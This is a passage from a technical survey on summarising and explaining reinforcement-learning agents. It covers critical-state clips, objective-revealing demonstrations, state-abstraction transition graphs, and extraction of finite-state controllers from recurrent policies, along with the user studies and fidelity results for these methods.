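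In a study of sixty people, one group saw critical states, another saw random states and a third watched a minute of driving. Everyone judged two policies, one of which had trained for less time and failed in some simple traffic situations. The policies had similar crash rates, with one crash per 640 steps for the weaker policy and one per 700 for the stronger. People who had seen critical states were significantly more willing to take control from the weaker policy than from the stronger one, while the other two groups showed no such difference. Trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly. The critical states also made people less willing to take control from either policy, so part of their effect was to increase trust in a car with known faults.

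In an earlier experiment in the same paper, people reacted much more to a visible mistake than to an omission, which points to a limit of any summary made of selected moments. The researchers wrote sets of critical states for the game Pong by hand, put at most one error in each, and showed them to 72 people. Trust fell sharply when the agent took a wrong action in a critical state. It did not fall significantly when an important state was missing from the set, although such an omission would mean that the agent had failed to recognise the state as important.

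### Demonstrations that reveal an objective

Showing whole manoeuvres avoids the need to score single actions. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) wanted passengers to predict how a self-driving car would behave in new traffic. They assumed that passengers can make these predictions if they understand the car's trade-offs, such as speed against distance from other cars. The car's reward was a weighted sum of five features, with weights $\theta^*$, and each demonstration was the best path under those weights in a particular traffic situation. Steering and acceleration were both continuous.

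The method treats the passenger as a Bayesian learner who considers many possible sets of weights $\theta$:

$$P(\theta \mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$$

Here $\xi_i$ is the path in the $i$-th demonstration, and $P(\xi_i\mid\theta)$ is how likely the passenger would consider that path if the car had weights $\theta$. The algorithm searches 21,216 traffic situations and adds demonstrations one at a time, each time choosing the one that most raises the probability of the true weights.

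When paths are continuous, a learner who reasons perfectly needs only one demonstration, because any other weights would have produced an at least slightly different path. People can't see such small differences, so Huang and colleagues tried several models of an imprecise viewer. In the one that worked best, the viewer rules out a set of weights only if the best path under those weights is more than a certain distance from the path shown. The algorithm then has to choose situations in which different weights lead to visibly different driving. Measuring the distance between paths again raises the problem of units, since someone has to decide how a metre of position compares with a degree of heading.

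The researchers recruited 191 people for the main experiment and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. After the demonstrations, each person saw six new situations and picked the car's path from four candidates. Scores combined accuracy with confidence. People scored higher after demonstrations chosen for an imprecise viewer than after the one chosen for a perfect reasoner (p = 0.025), but in a follow-up, the demonstrations for an imprecise viewer had no significant advantage over eight demonstrations from random situations (p = 0.23).

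The reason seems to be how people generalised. Those who saw the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, expected it always to merge in front, and they did worse on the missing case than people who had seen no merging at all. The researchers changed the algorithm to include an example of each manoeuvre the car could perform, such as braking behind a slow car and overtaking it. They recruited 63 more people across two new conditions. The new version beat random demonstrations, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). Demonstrations that covered every manoeuvre but were otherwise random did not beat the fully random ones. The number of demonstrations made almost no difference to people's scores.

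The order of examples may matter as well as their coverage. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes later work by Lee and colleagues in which a robot begins with simple examples, such as driving fast, and moves to harder ones, such as weaving through traffic.

This approach requires an agent whose behaviour follows from a compact set of weights, and many neural-network agents can't be described that way. The car in these experiments was also given the other car's full path when planning, so people never had to learn how it behaved under uncertainty.

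### Measures of interest for continuous control

In Sequeira and Gervasio's Frogger study, clips of several kinds of moments helped people judge an agent. The study relied partly on counting how often the agent had visited each state. Counting fails when states are continuous, because nearly all of them look equally rare. In *IxDRL*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2023) rebuilt their measures for neural-network agents. The new toolkit computes up to seven measures at each step, each on a scale from −1 to 1.

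| Measure | Basis of the calculation |
|---|---|
| Value | the reward that the agent expects from this state on |
| Confidence | how strongly the agent concentrates on a few actions |
| Goal conduciveness | how fast the value is rising or falling |
| Incongruity | how far the latest reward and value depart from the value expected one step earlier |
| Riskiness | the gap between the best and worst Q-values, or between the probabilities of the two likeliest actions |
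| Stochasticity | the spread of outcomes that the agent predicts for its actions |
| Familiarity | how closely several learned models agree about the next state |

Familiarity replaces visit counts. The toolkit normally measures confidence as entropy divided by its maximum, but it uses a different coefficient of dispersion for continuous actions. Riskiness is harder to adapt because a continuous action has no distinct second most likely value, and the alternative formula is the same gap between best and worst, which depends on the range of steering.

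Value, goal conduciveness and incongruity don't compare actions, so a wider range of actions doesn't affect them unless the agent behaves differently. They also use $V$, which approaches a stable limit as time steps shrink. Goal conduciveness still depends on the length of the time step, because the toolkit multiplies the change in value per step by 100 before compressing it onto the scale. If value rises by 0.01 per step, the score is 0.71. With five times as many steps per second, the same rise is 0.002 per step and the score is 0.20, unless the designer adjusts the multiplier.

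The toolkit's test of truly continuous actions was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that moves by applying torque at three joints. The agent's confidence averaged a low −0.8 across 1,000 recorded runs, but it rose and fell in a regular cycle. Confidence in the foot joint peaked at about 0.3 as the robot prepared to jump and was lowest in mid-air, where moving the foot changes little. The peaks mark useful moments, but the robot reaches one on every hop, so a summary of the highest peaks would probably show the same take-off several times.

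The paper's most detailed analyses are of its other two tests, Breakout and a StarCraft II battle, which both used discrete actions. In Breakout, the researchers grouped whole runs by their average scores. One group of 70 runs captured a single strategy, in which the agent cleared bricks at both sides of the wall and let the ball bounce above it. Sequeira and Gervasio did not test the toolkit on people, and their evidence about people comes from Frogger, where the frog had four discrete moves.

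### Selecting stretches of behaviour

When time steps are short, no single action within a hop, a merge or a swerve matters much, so it makes more sense to select the whole maneuver from beginning to end. One of the Frogger summaries did this by showing the agent going from a state of locally lowest value to one of locally highest value, such as from a dangerous spot on the road to safety on a lily pad. To find these sequences, Sequeira and Gervasio built a graph of every state the agent had visited, weighted each link by how often the agent had taken it, and searched for likely paths that ended at a high value.

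The 77 people in the analysis judged three agents from eleven kinds of summary. The researchers compared people's ranking of the agents with the agents' actual performance, using a distance from 0 (identical) to 1. A single stretch of at most 80 steps gave a distance of 0.12 for how far each agent could progress in the game and 0.02 for how much help it needed. Four short clips of common and rare situations did about equally well, at 0.06 on both. Variety helped only up to a point, and a longer summary with one clip of every kind confused people, giving distances of 0.52 and 0.24. People were least confident with this longer summary and most confident with the single stretch.

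*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) compares ways of demonstrating how an agent's policy has changed, but it does so in a grid with four discrete actions, so it leaves open how to choose moments when actions and time are continuous.

*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) gives a clear case in which single moments are not enough. Thirteen graduate students had to find the event that made a simulated car change its behaviour. In one version, the car drove normally until it was in a certain lane and above another car on the screen, when a second policy took over and tried to hit other cars. A picture of the car heading for a collision doesn't show what triggered the switch, so the user has to see what happened before it as well as after.

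The Frogger method needs a graph of states that the agent revisits, so it can't find such stretches for a car or Hopper until someone decides which of their states count as the same.

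## Dividing a continuous state space into regions

A designer can divide the state space of a car or a walking robot into regions and treat all the states in a region as one abstract state. A transition graph shows each abstract state as a circle, and an arrow between two circles gives the probability that the agent moves from one region to the other. The graph can show a whole policy on one page if there are few regions and each has a name that the user understands.

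The simplest division is a regular grid, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Even with only six dimensions, ten intervals on each give a million cells. The state in LunarLander, a standard test problem in which a craft lands between two flags, has two positions, two velocities, an angle and its rate of change, plus a contact sensor on each leg. An agent that practises for 500 landings of at most 400 steps each visits at most 200,000 states, and so at most a fifth of the million cells. A readable summary needs a few large regions, and it is hard to decide where to put their edges.

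### Cuts that separate one policy from another

*Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2022) divides LunarLander's state space into twelve regions. The method compares several policies, usually successive policies of one agent as it learns. Its data are triples $(i, s, s')$, where $i$ is the policy's number, $s$ is a state and $s'$ is the state one step later. The method uses neither actions nor Q-values, so the range of allowed steering can't distort it. Units don't matter much, since a cut at 100 centimetres is the same as a cut at 1 metre.

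To judge a division, the method counts how often each policy moves the agent from each region to each other region, or keeps it where it is. Dividing the counts by their total gives a distribution $J_i$ for policy $i$. A good division makes these distributions as different as possible, which Bewley and colleagues measure by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD} = H\Big(\sum_i \rho_i J_i\Big) - \sum_i \rho_i H(J_i)$$

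Here $H$ is entropy and $\rho_i$ is the weight given to policy $i$. The divergence is high if a single move between regions is strong evidence of which policy produced it. Adding regions never lowers the divergence, so the method subtracts a penalty of $\alpha$ for every cut.

Suppose an early policy never gets past a wall, while a later one spends half its time beyond it. With a single region, the two distributions are identical and the divergence is zero. A cut along the wall gives the early policy the distribution (1, 0) and the later one (0.5, 0.5), ignoring the few steps that cross. With equal weights, the entropy of the mixture is 0.56 and the average of the two entropies is 0.35, so the cut gains about 0.2. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, as in the researchers' experiments, the cut is worth making. A cut gains nothing if both policies cross it equally often and divide their time between its two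 sides in the same proportion.

The algorithm starts with one region that covers the whole state space. It tries every candidate cut along every dimension, makes the cut with the largest gain, and repeats this until no cut gains more than $\alpha$. The result is a tree of simple questions, such as whether the height is below 3, and every region is a box. A second stage cuts the training history into time windows in the same way, with a separate penalty for each window.

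This objective requires more than one policy. With only one, the divergence is always zero and the algorithm makes no cuts. To summarise a finished agent, the designer therefore has to supply something to compare it with, such as an earlier version of the agent. Even then, the summary leaves out whatever both versions do in the same way. For example, a car that braked well from its first day of training might have no region for braking.

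### The maze and the lander

In the maze, the agent moves a marker around a 10-by-10 square by setting its horizontal and vertical velocity. It earns 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 100 for entering a penalty area. Two walls, at heights 3 and 7, obstruct its path. From 750 training episodes, the method produced 12 regions and 10 time windows. Its first cut was at height 3 and its third at height 7, matching the walls, although the data contained only positions. Much of what the agent learned was evidently how to get past the walls.

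Bewley and colleagues then drew transition graphs for the third window and the last, with darker circles for regions that the agent visited more and darker arrows for more common moves. The later graph has fewer arrows, and moves towards the goal are more common. The region in the bottom left-hand corner has lost all its incoming arrows, so by then the agent was there only if an episode began there. A chart of all ten windows shows a setback during the sixth, when the agent often got stuck under the upper wall.

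For LunarLander, the researchers had the craft act at random for 250 episodes and then learn for another 250. All the cuts in time fell in the second half, as expected, because the craft's behavior didn't change in the first. Eight of the eleven cuts in space concerned horizontal position or velocity. The researchers attribute this to gravity, which controls most of the vertical motion, so that motion changed little during training. A user who wants to know how the craft controls its descent will find few regions that help.

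The numerical tests measured divergence, the quantity the algorithm optimizes. On simulated random walks, the algorithm's cuts gave a higher divergence than randomly placed cuts, and each additional cut increased it by less than the one before. Bewley and colleagues did not measure how well their graphs predict an agent's next move. They also did not test the graphs on users, and the people who read them successfully had built the method and knew both tasks.

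### Grouping by action, by density and by attention

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, took a single policy and began with its actions. Their Abstract Policy Graph first puts all recorded states with the same action into one group. It then splits the groups on yes-or-no features that affect how much reward the agent expects. The importance of a feature within a group is

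$$I = (q_0 - q_1)\sqrt{p_0\,p_1}$$

where $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the average expected rewards without and with the feature, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of states without and with it. If the averages are −7 and −3 and each kind of state makes up half the group, the size of the importance is 4 × 0.5, or 2. Splitting stops when no feature in any group exceeds a threshold, which was 1 in their experiments.

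Because the splits define the groups, each group has an exact description. In one of Topin and Veloso's examples, a simulated factory, the agent makes the final product if and only if it holds items 2 and 3. The number of groups grew slowly even as the factory grew to about a billion states. With data from 10% of the states, the graph still identified which features mattered in a given state more than 93% of the time. Topin and Veloso did not test the method on people. For a continuous space, someone has to turn every quantity into yes-or-no questions before using the method.

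McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022) designed *CAPS* to produce a graph that people without technical training could read. The method takes fewer than 500 steps of the agent's behaviour and mixes them with artificial points scattered evenly over the space. A decision tree learns to separate the real points from the artificial ones, and each dense clump of real points it encloses becomes a group. The clustering uses the agent's action and expected reward as well as the state. To name the groups, the user writes short statements such as "moving left slowly". The method labels each group with every statement that holds in more than a set share of its states, joined by "and" or "or".

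Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023), in *ASAP*, object to using actions to form groups. If a group exists because the agent accelerates in all of its states, then citing the group to explain why the agent accelerates is circular. Their method groups states by the features that the policy relies on. A neural network assigns each state to a group, and each group has a weight between 0 and 1 for every feature. The method uses these weights $g$ to blend the real state with a baseline, the state in which the agent starts:

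$$\hat{s} = s_{\text{baseline}} + g\,(s - s_{\text{baseline}})$$

A feature with weight 1 keeps its real value, while a feature with weight 0 takes its value from the baseline. Training adjusts the groups and weights so that the policy acts almost the same on the blended state as on the real one, while keeping the total weight as small as possible.

The weights then describe the group. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to get up a hill, one group contains states in which the car accelerates left because of its velocity, whatever its position. Another group has a weight of zero for both position and velocity. These zeros mean that the policy acts in those states as it would at the start, so swapping in the baseline changes nothing, not that the policy ignores position and velocity.

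### What people learned from the graphs

Of the four methods, only CAPS comes with a user study. *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) gives the fuller account of it. The researchers showed 163 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk a picture of the car in Mountain Car, with either one of three transition graphs or no graph. The graphs came from CAPS, Topin and Veloso's method, and an older method by Zahavy and colleagues that illustrates each group with pictures. Each person first chose the circle that matched the picture. The researchers then revealed the right circle and asked what the car would do next.

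| Graph | People | Right circle | Right action | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

People without a graph did much worse than chance, probably because they expected the car to drive straight at the flag. The abstracts of both papers report 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best graph, but those figures cover only the twenty people in each group who took the longest. Across all participants, CAPS leads by 70% to 16%.

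The cause of CAPS's lead is less clear, because only its graph had labels in words. The lead could come from better groups or from better captions, and the study can't separate the two. Using the same kind of captions on all three graphs would show which mattered. The test also used just three pictures from one episode of a task with two state dimensions. Once people had found the right circle, they only had to read the action off the arrows.

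Liu and colleagues ran a second study, in which 50 students asked "what if" questions about an agent. They report that at least 68.2% of the users became more confident that they understood it. This confidence is weak evidence of learning, because viewers of HIGHLIGHTS clips chose the better agent more often without being more confident.

### Few regions or faithful ones

A summary with fewer regions is easier to read but describes the agent less accurately. The four methods balance these differently. Bewley and colleagues set a penalty for each cut, and Topin and Veloso set a threshold for importance. Bekkemoen and Langseth ran their method several times and picked the number of groups by hand. CAPS users can choose the tree's depth or let the program find the depth that minimises the sum of three terms: the error in expected rewards, the average entropy of the actions within a group, and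 a penalty for each group. McCalmon and colleagues report that the size chosen this way gave the best combination of comprehension and clear-cut actions.

The sum is sensitive to the scale of the rewards, a weakness similar to those of importance scores. Its first term is a squared error in reward, so multiplying every reward by ten makes that term a hundred times larger while the other two stay the same. The program may then select a larger graph even though the agent behaves exactly as before.

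Fidelity has several meanings. McCalmon and colleagues measured it as the share of steps on which the agent took the action shown in the graph, over about 2,000 steps per task. CAPS matched or beat the two rival graphs in four of five tasks. The exception was a small grid, where Topin and Veloso's method could in effect memorise the right action for each state.

A summary can match a policy on most steps and still miss rare but vital actions. In Flappy Bird, the player has to flap at the right moments to steer a bird through gaps between pipes, and most of the time the right action is to do nothing. The summary "never flap" would match most of a good player's steps, but a bird that followed it would crash. Bekkemoen and Langseth used a stricter test that exposes such errors. They assigned each group a single action, used those actions to play the game in place of the policy, and compared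 the scores.

| Task | Groups | Score of the policy | Score of the groups | Score when plain distance forms the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 5 | −114 | −133 | −200 |
| Cart Pole | 5 | 500 | 500 | 44 |
| Acrobot | 10 | −73 | −96 | −500 |
| Flappy Bird | 11 | 480 | 458 | 2 |
| Swimmer | 10 | 306 | 338 | 51 |

Higher scores are better in every row. The last column shows that grouping nearby states captures a policy poorly, since two nearly identical states can require different actions. In Flappy Bird, five other grouping methods also scored about 2.

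A matching score doesn't prove that the groups act like the policy. In Swimmer they scored higher than the policy, so they must have behaved differently at least sometimes. For a user who wants to know what the agent will do, a summary that scores higher than the agent is still inaccurate. Reporting both the score and the share of matching actions, with rare actions counted separately, would reveal more errors than either measure alone.

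### Straight cuts and the choice of features

Box-shaped regions are easy to describe, but they fit some policies badly. Suppose a car can brake at 5 m/s². At speed $v$ it needs $v^2/(2\cdot 5)$ metres to stop, so a good policy starts braking 10 metres from an obstacle at 10 m/s, 40 metres away at 20 m/s, and 90 metres away at 30 m/s. A summary with a single distance threshold might be "brake within 40 metres". That is 30 metres too early at 10 m/s and 50 metres too late at 30 m/s, where the car would hit the obstacle at about 22 m/s.

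Further cuts approximate the curve with a series of steps. For speeds between 10 and 30 metres per second, the summary needs eight bands of speed, each with its own braking distance, to keep the error within 5 metres, and forty to keep it within 1 metre. Bewley and colleagues suggest regions of other shapes as an extension of their method, but expect these to be harder to interpret.

A better choice of feature can remove the staircase. If $d$ is the distance to the obstacle, the car has to decelerate at $v^2/(2d)$ to stop in time. The policy is to brake when this value reaches 5, so a single cut on this feature can represent it. But someone has to think of the feature, and the user has to understand it.

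The methods get their features from different people and at different stages. Topin and Veloso's method needs the designer's features before it groups any states. If the only distance feature is whether the obstacle is within 40 metres, more data won't correct the summary. CAPS applies the user's statements after it has formed the groups, so a poor statement can make a label worse but can't change the groups themselves. However, the statements may not fit the groups. One of its labels for Cart Pole, in which a cart balances a pole, begins "Pole is standing up and cart is either moving left or right", and the part about the cart is true of almost every state.

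Bewley and colleagues used whatever dimensions the simulator provided and named the lander's regions after seeing them. Bekkemoen and Langseth need no new statements, but their weights make sense only to a user who knows what each feature is, and they concede that this doesn't suit non-experts. Writing statements for a complicated task also takes a lot of work. In *SySLLM*, Ben-Porat, Amir and their co-authors instead have a language model write the summary from recorded runs.

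### Routes that the agent never takes

Even regions with good names and clear actions can mislead a user about where the agent goes. Suppose a warehouse robot carries parcels from a loading bay along a corridor to the shelves, then brings empty crates back the same way. The state includes the robot's load, but the summary groups all corridor states into one region. Half of the robot's exits from the corridor lead to the shelves and half to the bay, so the graph has two equally strong arrows out of that region. A user who follows the arrows from the bay will conclude that half of the parcels come straight back, although the robot has never brought one back.

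The arrows also misrepresent how long trips take. If every trip through the corridor takes 20 steps, the robot stays in the region on 95% of steps and leaves on 5%. Treating the graph as a Markov chain gives the correct average of 20 steps, but it also implies that 5% of trips end after one step and 13% last more than 40.

The full state has the Markov property, and grouping has destroyed it. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the loss with a wide hallway drawn as a grid, in which one whole row of cells becomes a single abstract state. An agent that enters this row on the left and moves forward comes out on the left, but the abstract state has no record of its column. No Markov model of the abstract states can then follow every path exactly. The best that it can offer is an average over the states in the group:

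$$T(x' \mid x, a) = \sum_{s \in x}\sum_{s' \in x'} T(s' \mid s, a)\,w(s)$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are regions, $a$ is an action and $w(s)$ is the weight of state $s$ within its region. In a graph built from recorded runs, the weights are the shares of visits. The arrows can therefore change when the agent starts more often on the left, even though its policy stays the same.

The arrows are reliable if all the states in a region have the same probabilities of leading to each of the other regions under the agent's policy. States that share an action may still differ in these probabilities, since the warehouse robot may drive at the same speed in both directions. Topin and Veloso assume the Markov property for their groups, and they tested how much error this causes. Their graphs predicted the agent's later actions correctly when actions had fixed results, but when results were partly random, accuracy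 fell steadily as the predictions reached further ahead. They considered the decline gentle enough to justify the assumption, but their factory has distinct stages of production, and predictions may well be less accurate for wide regions of a continuous space.

Bewley and colleagues offer a partial safeguard by showing, beside the graph for each time window of the lander, the one recorded episode that best matches its arrows, so the reader sees at least one route that the agent really took. For the warehouse robot, a designer could also split the corridor in two by the robot's load or by where it came from. The second split gives the graph a memory, much like the finite-state machines that researchers extract from an agent's own memory.

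All four methods assume that the agent sees the whole state, so splitting regions further can always correct the graph, though it also makes the graph larger. Splitting cannot always correct the graph when the agent acts on what it remembers. For example, dividing a building's states more finely would never show whether the delivery robot had read the notice about the lift.

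## Turning an agent's memory into a finite machine

If the delivery robot runs on a recurrent policy, a neural network that carries a vector of memory from step to step, it stores what it learned from the notice in a list of unlabelled numbers. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, suspected that many such vectors track only a few discrete facts, which for the robot might include whether it has read the notice. They developed a way to convert the network into a finite-state controller, like the five-node one for the tiger problem.

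### From numbers to nodes

At every step, the networks they studied reduce the latest observation to a list of features $f_t$, choose an action from the current memory $h_t$, and compute the next memory from both:

$$h_{t+1} = \delta(f_t, h_t)$$

The features and the memory are both continuous. The method replaces each of them with a code in which every entry is −1, 0 or 1. It does this with a quantised bottleneck, a small extra network made of an encoder $E$ and a decoder $D$:

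$$b(x) = D(\text{quantize}(E(x)))$$

The encoder turns $x$ into a list of numbers between −1 and 1, the middle step rounds each number, and the decoder produces a reconstruction of $x$ from the rounded code. If the reconstruction is close to $x$, the code has kept nearly everything in $x$.

Rounding makes the bottleneck harder to train. A tiny change in the encoder's weights usually doesn't change the rounded values, so the training algorithm gets no signal about which way to adjust the weights. Koul and colleagues used the standard "straight-through" estimator, which skips the rounding when it computes the adjustments. The whole procedure has six steps.

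1. Run the trained agent and record its memory vectors and features.
2. Train one bottleneck on the memory vectors and another on the features.
3. Insert both into the network, so that every memory and every observation passes through a code. If the agent now plays worse, train it further to match the original network's action probabilities.
4. Run the new network and record each memory code, the observation code that came next, the memory code that followed and the action.
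5. Treat each distinct memory code as a node and each distinct observation code as a symbol, and write the recorded transitions in a table.
6. Merge the nodes and symbols that the table gives no reason to keep apart.

The result is a Moore machine, a controller in which the current node alone determines the action. Far fewer codes occur in practice than are possible. A code with 64 entries can take about $3\times10^{30}$ values, but an agent that played Pong used about 380, and merging reduced these to three or four nodes.

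### Tasks with known answers

The best evidence for the method comes from tasks for which the researchers already knew the right machine. In the first, Mode Counter, the world is in one of four hidden modes, and the agent has to choose the matching action at every step. The task has three versions. In Amnesia, the latest observation is enough to identify the mode. In Blind, the observations contain no information, so the agent has to count steps. In Tracker, the agent has to both count steps and check the observation at the right moments.

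Koul and colleagues trained a network on each version and tried four combinations of code lengths. In 11 of the 12 trials, they recovered the smallest machine that plays perfectly, which has four nodes for Amnesia and ten for each of the others. These machines show how the agent uses its memory. The machine for Blind has a single observation symbol, so nothing the agent sees can change its path. In the machine for Amnesia, each symbol leads to the same node from every node, so the past makes no difference.

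The twelfth trial, which used the shortest codes on Tracker, produced a machine that chose correctly 98% of the time but had 50 nodes instead of ten. In a second test, networks judged whether strings of 0s and 1s obeyed a rule. For the rule "an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s", a 16-entry code gave the correct machine with four nodes. An 8-entry code gave a machine with 115 nodes that was right 96% of the time. In both tests, a small loss of accuracy came with a machine five to thirty times too large. A designer who gets a huge diagram can't tell from its size whether the policy is complicated or the conversion was poor. Accuracy was the better guide in these tests, since every machine that scored 100% was also the smallest possible.

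### Six Atari games

The researchers then converted networks that played six Atari games, for which they did not know what the right machine would look like. The ranges below cover four combinations of code lengths.

| Game | Score of the network | Score of the machine | Nodes | Observation symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 24–33 | 1 |
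| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

The Pong machine made no significant use of memory. It had one node for each action, and each symbol led to the same node whatever the current node was. The Freeway and Bowling machines did not use the picture. In Freeway, the agent pressed "up" at every step. In Bowling, it played an opening sequence of moves and then repeated a loop. Koul and colleagues say this is not obvious from watching the agent play. Someone who saw only clips would probably assume that it was aiming at the pins.

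In Breakout and Space Invaders, the machines scored much lower than the networks. The bottlenecks had learned from recorded play and reproduced rare moments badly. For example, after clearing the first board in Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue, but the machine never pressed it and the game timed out. As with "never flap" in Flappy Bird, the missing action is rare but vital. Nearly half of the agent's score in Breakout depends on it.

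Koul and colleagues did not work out what the codes stood for in any of the games. Someone reading the Pong diagram could tell that a certain symbol leads to a certain move, but not what the agent has to see for that symbol to occur.

### Whether the smallest machine misleads

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020), Danesh, Koul and colleagues tried to attach meanings to the nodes and concluded that merging had made this harder. In the merged machine for Ms. Pac-Man, a single node covered frames from early in the game, frames with a ghost right beside the player and frames from near the end, and no ordinary description fits all of these.

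Merging nodes can mislead a user about what the agent responds to. Suppose that an agent repeats the moves left, left, right, and that it always sees frame A after the first move, frame B after the second and frame C after the third. The recorded machine is a ring of three nodes with one exit each, so the agent's moves don't depend on what it sees. The first two nodes share an action, and their entries in the table never conflict because the first has an entry only for frame A and the second only for frame B. The algorithm therefore merges them into one "left" node, which stays put on frame A and moves to "right" on frame B. The merged machine produces the same moves, but a user will conclude that the agent waits for frame B before moving right.

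This happened on a large scale in Boxing. In one case, the original machine was a chain of 1,274 nodes with no branches. After merging, it had 19 nodes and 109 observation symbols, and the next node depended on the observation at every node.

Danesh and colleagues therefore left the nodes unmerged and simplified only the drawing. They replaced each run of choice-free nodes with one arrow showing the run's length, unrolled loops that the agent went round only once, and combined parallel arrows. The remaining nodes are decision points, where the next node depends on what the agent sees. A machine for Bowling with 630 nodes had only five decision points.

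The simplified Pong machine had one decision point, at the start of each round, where the agent entered one of three loops. The choice depended on the ball's starting position, which differed very slightly between odd and even rounds. The network had learned a separate loop for each, although it didn't need to. To find out what determined the choice, the researchers computed which pixels had influenced the observation code. The important ones were around the ball and the tips of the paddles, which could wrongly suggest that the agent reads the ball's position and plans its shot.

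They confirmed this by pruning. At one decision point at a time, they kept only the most common branch, and they made the change permanent if the score didn't drop. This removed every decision point in all seven games without lowering the score. The Pong agent still scored 21, and one Space Invaders machine went from 102 decision points to none. Agents trained with a different and stronger algorithm gave the same result.

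The two papers seem to disagree about Pong, but both descriptions can fit because these versions of the games contain no randomness. Koul and colleagues found that the policy reacts to the picture and doesn't need its memory, while the pruned machine plays from memory alone. The picture always shows how far the sequence has got, so an agent that follows the pictures makes the same moves as one that counts steps. Recordings of normal play can't distinguish the two, though moving the ball to a new starting place probably would. A summary of such a machine should list the conditions the recordings covered.

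Pruning also has a drawback, because it changes the policy. The pruned Pong diagram shows what the agent needs to win, but someone using it to predict the original agent would expect the wrong loop in some rounds.

Observations did matter in the three control tasks that involved chance. For Cart Pole, pruning left four nodes and two decision points. The machine pushes the cart left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold, then pushes it right. This rule is short enough to remember. For LunarLander, pruning removed only 11 of 195 decision points and left 1,387 nodes. The researchers reported that the distance to the ground usually mattered most, but they found it hard to describe the whole machine concisely.

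In Atari games with randomness, the machines from different runs shared few nodes. The paper offers two explanations, and the evidence doesn't decide between them. The conversion may be too crude, or the networks may really have memorised many separate sequences.

Neither paper tested its diagrams on users, and Danesh and colleagues intended theirs for researchers and advanced practitioners. The agent sees the whole state in the control tasks and nearly all of it in the Atari games, so the evidence that these methods can reveal an agent's memory of hidden information comes mainly from Mode Counter.

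### Controllers that copy a policy from outside

*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) presents Lexpop, a method that builds finite controllers for much larger problems with hidden states. Its purpose is verification, since engineers can only estimate a recurrent policy's performance through simulation but can calculate a finite controller's performance exactly if they have a model of the world.

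Lexpop records what the trained agent observed and did, then builds a controller that would have acted as similarly as possible, without using the network's memory vector. It can build the controller in two ways. The first uses an existing algorithm called Alergia, which arranges the recorded runs in a tree where runs that begin the same way share a branch, then merges points after which the agent's behaviour appears statistically similar. The second trains another network whose memory can only be in one of a fixed number of nodes, with the number chosen by the designer. Lexpop then runs this network on every combination of node and observation and records the probabilities of each action and each next node, which together define the controller.

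Hudák and colleagues designed the second network to avoid three weaknesses of the bottlenecks. The number of possible codes grows exponentially with their length, the codes can't represent random memory changes, and the straight-through estimator gives biased gradient estimates. The second network produces a probability for each node directly, so the number of nodes never exceeds the limit the designer sets.

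The tests covered seven problems, with three nodes in each controller. On the problem with the most observations, a pursuit problem with 314,000 states, the recurrent policy reached its goal with probability 0.85 and the controller with probability 0.84. Saynt, a leading conventional solver, reached 0.58 in the same half hour. Saynt did better on one problem, earning about 12 points more than both the recurrent policy and the controller.

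The three-node controller for the pursuit problem is still hard to read because the problem has 158,000 observations. The controller needs an entry for each combination of node and observation, up to 474,000 in all, and each entry contains probabilities for the actions and for the next node. A user would learn almost nothing about this policy from a diagram with three circles. Also, as with the groups in *ASAP*, the copy may score about the same as the original without acting like it.

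Some policies lose performance when they are converted into a small finite machine. Hudák and colleagues also trained single policies to handle thousands of variants of a problem. In one case, with 7,056 variants, the copy fell further behind the recurrent policy as that policy improved. The copying network matched the original when it was allowed a continuous memory, so the restriction to a few nodes had caused the loss. A short diagram of that policy would have to leave out something that affects its score.

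A controller is easier to follow if each node stands for a recognisable behaviour. Saulières describes a 2020 method in which a "student" policy learns from a "teacher". The student is a state machine from the start, with a separate sub-policy for each mode. The user still has to read the sub-policies and the rules for switching between them.

### Trees in place of tables

Azeem and colleagues keep the nodes of a finished controller and turn each table inside them into a decision tree of yes-or-no questions. Each node has a table of moves and a second table that gives the next node for every combination of current and next observation.

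The algorithm builds the tree by picking the question that best separates the answers in the table, splitting the rows by it, and repeating this on each part until all the rows in it give the same answer. The table is the policy, so the user needs a tree that fits it perfectly, and the agent then performs exactly as before. In ordinary machine learning, a tree that fits every row has usually learned the noise in its data. The most important questions tend to come first, so a user can read the top of the tree and leave the exceptions for later.

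The tests in the trees make sense to a reader only if the observations consist of named features, such as "can go left". Trees built on the codes from a quantised bottleneck would instead test, for example, whether the twelfth entry is −1.

The example of a mouse in a maze shows how the trees work. The mouse senses only the walls around its cell. A passage runs along the top of the maze, and three corridors lead down from it. The middle corridor ends in cheese and the other two end in traps. Azeem and colleagues give each pattern of walls a colour. The corridor cells are all blue, because the mouse can only go up or down in them. Along the top, the left-hand corner is green, the junction with the middle corridor is white, the right-hand corner is cyan, and the two cells in between are yellow.

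The mouse starts in a random blue cell and can't tell which corridor it is in. Its controller has two nodes.

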